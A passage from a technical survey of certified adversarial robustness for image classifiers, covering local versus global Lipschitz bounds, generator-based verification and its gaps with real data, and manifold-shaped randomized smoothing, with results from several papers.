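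Goujon's theorem does not limit the size of the network, and much of the accuracy loss may come from using networks that are too small. The gains from wider networks fit this explanation. The amount of training data also matters. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy.

Designers who want a global Lipschitz bound have to give up some layers. The standard transformer attention layer has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by weights that themselves depend on the input. Replacements exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

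### Training for small local constants

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by constraining the network only near each training image.

1. Interval arithmetic gives a range for every unit over a ball around the image.
2. If a unit's output cannot change in that range, the method deletes its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it.
3. The product of the norms of the reduced matrices is the local bound. Deleting rows or columns never increases a norm, so this bound never exceeds the global product.
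4. The training loss uses the local bound in place of the global one.

Huang and colleagues also cap each ReLU at a trainable upper limit. A unit whose input stays above its cap has a constant output, so the method can delete it as well. An extra loss term encourages units to become constant.

Their toy network shows the effect. It has three inputs, two layers with diagonal weights 3, 2 and 1, ReLUs capped at 1, and an output that sums the last three units. The global bound is $3\times3\times\sqrt3\approx15.6$. When the input $(1,-1,0)$ changes by up to 0.1, the first unit in each layer stays at its cap and the second stays at zero. Only the third can vary, so the local bound is 1, which is exact. Without caps, the first unit would also vary, and the local bound would be 12.7.

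The following table compares global and local training on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 for the architecture with six convolutional layers. BCP is an earlier method that combines the global constant with interval bounds.

| Training loss and activation | Global: clean | Global: certified | Local: clean | Local: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, ReLU | 70.7% | 49.3% | 76.4% | 51.3% |
| BCP, ReLU | 65.7% | 51.3% | 70.7% | 54.3% |
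| Best certified result with MaxMin | 75.3% | 59.2% | 77.4% | 60.7% |

The local bound helps mainly during training. Applying it afterwards to a network trained with BCP raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. When a network was trained with the local bound and the BCP loss, the global bound alone certified 51.0% of images, about the same as for the BCP network. Its clean accuracy was 5 points higher than the BCP network's.

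Certification takes more computation than a single run, because every image has its own matrices and norms. For one layer, power iteration took 137 steps on average to converge. But the global bound certified 51.0% of the images and an attack succeeded on 35.2%, so only the remaining 13.8% needed a local bound.

Global methods have since moved well ahead, and LipNeXt certifies 73.2% at the same radius without synthetic data. Deleting constant units would probably do little for such networks, because an $n$ by $n$ orthogonal matrix keeps a norm of exactly 1 after deletions if more than $n$ rows and columns remain in total. Huang and colleagues could delete somewhat more than 45% of the rows and columns in their networks. Deleting 45% would leave $1.1n$ in total, so the norm would stay at 1 and the local bound would equal the global one.

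*SPLITZ* (2024) constrains the local Lipschitz constant of the first half of a classifier as part of a randomized smoothing method. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) finds that training with noise reduces estimated local constants, but these estimates cannot be used for certification.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, start from an adversarially trained network and replace influential ReLUs with linear functions. They choose ReLUs that may switch on or off near the data and that have wide ranges and large weights in the next layer. They report that fine-tuning then gives local $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constants comparable to those of networks trained for certification, along with better certified robustness.

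According to their theory, replacing a switching ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 never raises the true local Lipschitz constant. This is false in general. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always zero, but replacing its first unit with $\gamma x$ gives slopes of $\gamma$ and $\gamma-1$, so the constant is at least 0.5 for any $\gamma$. The reported improvement more likely comes from tighter computation, since a linear unit has one known slope.

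### Global and local guarantees compared

| | Global constant | Local bound on an image box |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every image, including those no generator produces | Images in the box, with the radius capped at its edge |
| Attacker | May change any pixels, up to the certified distance | The same, but the altered image must stay in the box |
| Cost per input | One run of the network | One run per image, after a separate computation for each box |
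| Retraining | Needed for useful radii | Not needed, though radii are often tiny without it |
| Dependence on a generator | None | The generator determines which boxes to certify |
| Tightness | Good if every layer preserves distances | Good on very small boxes; often no better than global on larger ones |
| Deterministic? | Yes, if the software accounts for rounding | The same for each box; coverage of the generator's output is a probability |

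The best argument for a global certificate is that an attacker does not have to stay on the data manifold. Changing a few pixels usually produces an image that no generator would produce, and the global certificate covers it without further work. It also scales easily to large test sets. Shi and colleagues' linear bounds took about 11 seconds per region on a small CIFAR-10 network, so bounding 10,000 test images separately would take about 30 hours. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one forward pass per image.

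Training for certification also produces much larger radii than analysing a network afterwards. Xu and Sivaranjani's local bounds gave a mean radius of 0.0122 for a handwritten-digit network trained with a Jacobian penalty. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a digit classifier trained with GloRo's global bound certified 50.1% of images at a radius of 1.58, about 130 times that mean. Its clean accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 99.0% after standard training.

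Local bounds are most useful when retraining is impossible or the accuracy loss is unacceptable. An auditor may have to assess a network that is already in use, or one with layers that lack a finite global Lipschitz constant. A local analysis can also show where a network is fragile, which a global constant cannot do because it is the same for every region. However, a local bound holds only for images within its region, so each new region needs a new bound.

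Bounds on a generator can also address changes that are too large for any of these pixel radii, such as a head turning. A 1-Lipschitz classifier helps because the composed constant is then at most the generator's own constant. For the small digit VAE in Jordan and Dimakis's tests, covering a latent box of half-width 0.05 then requires a margin of about 8.3, instead of the 500 needed when the classifier's constant is 60. This is still well above the margin of 2.2 that corresponds to a certified radius of 1.58. For a box of half-width $h$, the bound on the $\ell_2$ distance from the central image is $\sqrt{681\,h}$, which falls only with the square root of $h$. Reducing it to 1.58 requires a half-width of about 0.004, so the bound on the generator is now the main obstacle.

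## Checking that the generator stands for real data

A proof about the output of $g$ applies to real photographs and scans only to the extent that $g$ imitates them, even if the bound on the generator is tighter. Measurement is the only way to determine how closely $g$ imitates real data, because the proof would be equally valid for a generator that produced only static.

### Three gaps

The image set can differ from what a classifier meets in use in three ways.

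| Gap | Effect on the certificate | How it shows | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images: real images that $g$ cannot produce | It does not cover them | Blurred or altered reconstructions | Distance from held-out real images to the closest images $g$ can produce |
| Unrealistic images: generated images unlike any real one | Proofs fail for irrelevant reasons, and probabilities include images that never occur | Unrecognisable counterexamples | Inspection of random samples and counterexamples |
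| Off-manifold attacks: deliberate changes that leave the image set | It gives no protection | Attacks on pixels need much smaller changes than attacks on latent vectors | The smallest successful change of each kind |

Real images that the generator cannot produce are the most dangerous, because the verifier never checks them and so gives no warning about them. With a VAE, one can encode a held-out image, decode it and measure the difference. A GAN has no encoder, so one searches for the latent vector whose image is closest to the held-out one. Any latent vector gives a valid upper bound on the distance from the held-out image to the nearest image the generator can produce, so a poor search can only make that distance look larger than it is. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) summarises the common view that GANs make sharper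 images but omit more of the variety in real data, while VAEs include more of that variety but make blurrier images.

A normalizing flow is invertible, so it can reproduce every image exactly, but the image's latent vector may still fall outside the certified region. Other generators should be checked for this too, by encoding held-out images and counting how many fall in the certified boxes. The prior mass $P(B)$ is a poor substitute for this check if the encodings of real images are distributed differently from the prior.

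Unrealistic generated images mostly make a certificate harder to get, but they also distort its probabilities. Suppose a proof covers 90% of the prior's mass and 20% of generated images are unrealistic. In the worst case, all the unrealistic images are in the covered part, and the proof covers only $0.7/0.8=87.5\%$ of the realistic ones.

### From a generated image to a real one

A Lipschitz bound can carry a label from a generated image to a real one nearby. Suppose a real image $x$ lies within distance $\rho$ of $g(z)$, which $f$ labels $y$ with margin $m$. Let $L$ bound the Lipschitz constant of $f$ on the image box widened by $\rho$ in every pixel direction. The widened box is convex and contains both images, so their score vectors differ by at most $L\rho$. As in the margin certificate, the gap between $y$ and any other class then shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\rho$. So $x$ has label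 $y$ whenever

$$m>\sqrt2\,L\,\rho .$$

The margin at $x$ is still at least $m-\sqrt2L\rho$. If $L$ also holds on the box widened by $m/(\sqrt2L)$, then $x$ has a certified radius of its own,

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}-\rho .$$

The reconstruction error is subtracted from the radius. In the cat example from the first section, with a margin of 2.8 and $L=10$, the error must be very small to leave a positive radius.

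| $\rho$ | Error per pixel, spread over 784 pixels | Margin used up | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 2.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.004 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 0.198 | 0.007 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 1.34 | 0.048 | 19.0 | none |

The last row is the realistic one. In the CIVET experiments, the ordinary convolutional VAE for handwritten digits had a mean squared error of 0.0023 per pixel, which corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{784\times0.0023}\approx1.34$. A classifier with a margin of 2.8 would need a Lipschitz constant below about 1.5 to tolerate an error of that size.

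The argument can work on digits for networks trained to have a small global Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz classifier needs a margin of 1.9, and the GloRo-trained digit classifier was certified at a radius of 1.58 on half of its test images. If generated digits have similar margins, the argument would work for about half of them and leave a certified radius of at least 0.24. It is far from working for small colour photographs at present, because the corresponding VAE had an error of 0.0041, or a distance of 3.5, which is 25 times the usual certified radius of 0.141.

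The argument is useful for real images that nobody has seen yet. If a direct verifier has proved a margin of at least $m$ for every image generated from a latent box, the label extends to every future image within $\rho$ of that image set. The argument is unnecessary for an image $x$ already at hand, since one can run $f$ on $x$ and use the margin there.

The bound is also pessimistic, because reconstruction error is mostly blur and $f$ is probably much more sensitive to other changes of the same size. An alternative that takes little compute is to run $f$ on held-out images and on their reconstructions, and count how often the labels agree. This gives a statistical link between real and generated images without requiring a Lipschitz constant.

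### What held-out images can establish

A guarantee needs a bound $\rho$ on reconstruction error that nearly all real images meet, because many images will exceed the average error. If 299 independent held-out images all lie within $\rho$ of the image set, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of real images lie farther away. The same calculation applies to how often a real image and its reconstruction have the same label. In both cases $g$, $f$ and $\rho$ must be fixed before anyone looks at the test images.

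This falls well short of testing the manifold hypothesis itself. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

- Most of the probability lies near some smooth surface. Independent held-out data can certify this.
- All possible data lie near the surface. This needs an extra assumption that no part of the data is too rare to show up in a sample, and the data cannot confirm that assumption.
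- The data themselves form a manifold. Finding a smooth surface nearby does not prove this at all.

For example, points that fill a slab 0.01 thick all lie within 0.005 of a flat sheet, but the slab has one more dimension than the sheet. No finite sample with noise larger than the thickness could distinguish the slab from the sheet. Certification needs only the claim about probability. If 99% of real images lie within $\rho$ of the image set, the argument above applies whether or not they form a manifold.

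The held-out images must come from the setting where people will use the classifier. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error by weighting each mistake by the probability of meeting that input in operation. The same weighting makes sense here. A generator may reproduce images from one hospital's scanner almost perfectly but do badly on another's, and a test set from only the first hospital would not reveal this.

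### Distribution-aware testing and verification

Testing tools that ignore the data distribution produce many irrelevant images. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three programs that generate test images for classifiers. They trained a VAE on the classifier's training data and scored each test image by how well the VAE could reconstruct it. They counted images that scored below a threshold as invalid. For handwritten digits, they set the threshold to separate real digits from photographs of clothing.

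On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, meaning that they were images the classifier would never receive in use. One program, DeepConcolic, generated only invalid tests. Invalid tests also inflated neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates, which testers use to measure thoroughness. In one case, they raised it from 69% to 81%.

Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to the objective that one of the programs, DeepXplore, maximises. With this change, DeepXplore found 5.6 times as many valid tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for photographs of house numbers. Some improvement was to be expected, because the same VAE guided the search and scored the results.

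Their check with a different model is more worrying. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of the tests that the program DLFuzz generated for three of the digit classifiers, and under 1% for a fourth. PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, rejected all of them. Dola and colleagues also note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can assign higher densities to images of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. A realism score from a single model is weak evidence, so it is still worth looking at the images.

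Toledo and colleagues applied the idea to verification by joining a VAE's decoder to the classifier. One of their 20 properties for clothing images required any image classified as a sneaker to score higher as a sandal than as a shirt. They ran four attack methods and three verifiers on each property, with and without the decoder.

Each counterexample was scored by how closely a larger VAE could reproduce it, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The median score was below 0.1 for attacks without the decoder and above 0.6 for attacks with it. The images found without the decoder looked like random noise, while many of those found with it resembled boots, trousers or sandals. However, the counterexamples found with the decoder also tended to score higher than real test images. The score evidently measures how easily a VAE can reproduce an image, which is not quite the same as realism.

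One of the verifiers, nnenum, also proved properties that no verifier could prove without the decoder. Toledo and colleagues report 25 such proofs, which must include repeated runs, since they ran each of the 20 properties five times. The proofs cover latent vectors with both coordinates between $-3$ and $3$, which is 99.5% of the prior's mass. This is far more than any of the proofs over 100 latent coordinates could cover, but the decoder had only two latent coordinates and one hidden layer of 24 units. Such a small generator must miss a great deal of real clothing. Shrinking the generator makes it easier to cover the prior but harder to cover the data, and the proofs show only how much of the prior is covered.

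They also tested a much larger network that steers a drone from camera images, using only attacks because the verifiers could not handle it. The attack found violations of all ten properties without a generator, six with a VAE and two with a GAN. The VAE's images were blurry, and the GAN's were sharper but had fewer recognisable road features. It is hard to tell how many of the missing violations were irrelevant and how many required images the generators could not produce.

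A decoded counterexample helps to show whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, which is one argument for generator-based verification. But a timeout or a successful proof returns no counterexample. If a generator could produce only ten clear images of the digit seven, proofs would be easy and no image would look strange. Only testing the generator against held-out data would reveal that it leaves out most sevens.

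### Attacks that leave the image set

Improving the generator cannot remove off-manifold attacks, because the attacker can choose any pixels. To measure how much this matters, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*) generated images with a DCGAN that had 100 latent coordinates. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the classifier's label, first among generated images only and then among all pixel arrays. The table gives the 25th percentile of the change sizes they found, as a fraction of the average image norm.

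| Data and classifier | Among generated images | Among all images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
| House numbers, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| Photographs, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| Photographs, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4.2 |

A certificate restricted to generated images could thus overstate robustness to an attacker who edits pixels by a factor of 30. The ratio varies too much between classifiers for a general correction factor to work.

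Fawzi and colleagues also give a way to turn robustness on the image set into robustness everywhere. Before classifying an input, replace it with the nearest image that $g$ can produce. If no generated image within distance $r$ of $g(z)$ has a different label, then the new classifier keeps its label at $g(z)$ under any pixel change smaller than $r/2$. To see why, let $x'$ be the altered image and $g(z')$ its replacement. Since $g(z')$ is at least as close to $x'$ as $g(z)$ is,

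$$\|g(z')-g(z)\|\le\|g(z')-x'\|+\|x'-g(z)\|\le 2\,\|x'-g(z)\|<r .$$

This makes the on-manifold Lipschitz constant useful against unrestricted attackers, because the constant certifies a suitable $r$. For a real image at distance $\rho$ from the image set, the same steps give a radius of $r/2-\rho$, where $r$ is now the value for the image's replacement and the reconstruction error $\rho$ is again subtracted.

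Finding the nearest generated image is difficult because it requires a non-convex search over latent vectors, and gradient descent may stop at a vector whose image is farther away. The inequality then fails, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### A smooth generator limits every classifier

The main theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives an upper limit on robustness that holds for every classifier. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, among all regions of latent space holding half of the probability, a half-space (a region with a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded by a distance $t$.

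For two equally likely classes, the most robust classifier splits the latent space with a flat boundary through the origin. The distance from a latent vector to that boundary is the absolute value of a single Gaussian coordinate, which is below 0.67 half of the time. The distribution of this distance does not depend on the number of latent coordinates $d$, although the typical length of a latent vector grows like $\sqrt d$.

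Since a latent step of $t$ moves the image by at most $L_g t$, the share of generated images whose label changes under some perturbation of size $\eta$ or less is at least

$$2\,\Phi(\eta/L_g)-1 .$$

At $\eta=2L_g$ this is 95%. The limit is lower with more classes, because more boundaries must fit into the same space. With ten equally likely classes, at least half of all latent vectors lie within 0.36 of one with a different label.

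That figure applies to latent certificates directly, without any assumption about the smoothness of $g$. For at least half of random latent vectors, the largest cube centred there with a single label has a half-width of at most 0.36. With 100 latent coordinates, such a cube holds at most about $10^{-55}$ of the prior's mass. Some of the difficulty in covering the prior with boxes is therefore not the verifiers' fault. (Long, thin boxes can do better, as the half-space shows.)

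In pixel space, the limit on robustness is still far above what classifiers achieve. For the DCGANs above, Fawzi and colleagues estimate that a quarter of images must have an adversarial example within 36% of the average image norm for house numbers and 10% for CIFAR-10. The attacks succeeded at a tenth of these distances or less. Both percentages depend on a sampled estimate of the generator's smoothness, so they are not certified limits. For CIFAR-10, 10% of the norm is at least ten times the standard certified radius of 0.141. It is between 1.4 and 3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, depending on which pixel value counts as zero.

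The theorem still holds, with a looser bound, when the generator is imperfect. Suppose generated images must be moved by an average distance of $\delta$ to match the distribution of real images. Then, for two equally likely classes, the average distance from a real image to one with a different label is at most $0.80\,L_g+\delta$.

A small $L_g$ made certification easier in the earlier sections, but a smoother generator also lowers the upper limit on how robust any classifier can be on its images. Part of the reason is that a continuous generator with a single latent space cannot jump between classes. Between a 3 and an 8, it must produce intermediate images. If real digits leave a gap there, those images are unrealistic and the limit is partly an artefact of the generator. Fawzi and colleagues note that a conditional generator, which uses a different function for each class, does not count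 as smooth in their sense. Separate generators for each class, such as VeriFlow's, therefore avoid the limit.

They also argue that if human vision resists small changes to an image, then no very smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images.

### Certifying without a generator

One can also take the directions of natural variation from the data instead of from a generator. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) does this with a form of randomized smoothing. Ordinary smoothing adds equally strong noise to every pixel, while this form shapes the noise to match the differences between similar training images.

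1. Find the 500 training images closest to the input $x$.
2. Compute the directions $u_j$ in which these neighbours vary, and their variance $\lambda_j$ along each.
3. Add Gaussian noise to $x$ with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ along $u_j$, and classify the noisy copies. They use 30 copies to pick the winning label and 100 more to estimate its share of the vote.
4. Compute a lower bound $p$ on that share, with 99.9% confidence. If $p$ is above one half, certify an ellipsoid around $x$ that extends $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ along each $u_j$.

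The proof rescales each direction by $1/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, which makes the noise equally strong in all of them. The standard smoothing theorem then gives a ball of radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and undoing the rescaling stretches the ball into the ellipsoid. Even if all 100 copies agree, $p$ is only 0.933, so the radius before stretching is at most $1.5\,\sigma$.

The certificate is valid even if the neighbours describe the data manifold poorly, but its relevance depends on how well they describe it. Niazi and colleagues prove that the estimated ellipsoid approaches an ideal one if the data lie on a smooth manifold. Using more neighbours reduces the sampling error, but the added neighbours lie farther along the curved manifold, where a flat approximation is less accurate. In their tests, 250 to 750 neighbours generally worked best.

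The ellipsoid is flat in nearly all directions, because the images have 150,528 colour values and 500 neighbours vary in at most 499 directions. Changing a single pixel will almost always move an image outside the ellipsoid, so this method does not address off-manifold attacks either.

The main test used a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA photographs with 92% accuracy. At $\sigma=1$, the new method certified the correct label for 86 of 100 test images, compared with 45 for ordinary smoothing. The noise was so strong that ordinary smoothing labelled every image "not smiling", so it was right only on the images without smiles.

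The same $\sigma$ can give different amounts of noise in the two methods. Ordinary smoothing applies $\sigma$ to every colour value, while this method multiplies the neighbours' spread by $\sigma$. Niazi and colleagues therefore added two comparisons with the same overall noise size as their method. One spreads the noise over all pixels, and the other spreads it evenly over the neighbours' directions.

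| $\sigma$ | Noise size: ordinary | Noise size: manifold | Certified: ordinary | Certified: all pixels, matched size | Certified: neighbours' directions, even | Certified: manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 93% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 30.3 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 388 | 60.5 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |

Ordinary smoothing used 6.4 times as much noise throughout. Matching the amount of noise removes the whole difference between the methods at $\sigma=0.1$ and most of it at $\sigma=0.5$, but very little at $\sigma=1$. At $\sigma=1$, the gain comes mainly from keeping the noise within the neighbours' directions. Scaling the noise by their variance adds only four images out of 100, which could be chance.

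Two further choices affect the comparison. An image counts as certified if its radius is above zero, however small, so the percentages are not based on regions of equal size. Niazi and colleagues also used the classifier unchanged, although randomized smoothing normally uses one trained on noisy images. Such training would probably help most where the noise covers all pixels.

The noise consists of weighted pixel differences between photographs. The faces in CelebA are aligned, so this produces plausible changes to mouths, eyes and skin tone. If objects appeared in different places from one photograph to the next, it would produce double exposures, the same problem that limited convex enclosures of generated images. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits aligned images better than ordinary photographs.

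A more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only if the noise keeps the shape computed for $x$. In use, the system receives an altered image $x'$, finds the neighbours of $x'$ and computes a different noise shape from them. This shape defines a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate does not cover.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the label is B between 0.4 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. At $x=0$, with a noise standard deviation of 1, 93% of noisy copies get label A, so the certified radius is about 1.5. The point $x'=0.5$ is well inside that radius and also gets label A under the same noise. But if the neighbours of $x'$ are close together, so that the standard deviation there is 0.05, 95% of its noisy copies get label B.

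The certificate therefore suits an audit, where the original image is available and its noise shape can be reused for every altered version. Protecting a deployed system would require either one noise shape for a whole region of inputs or a proof that the shape changes slowly enough between neighbouring images.
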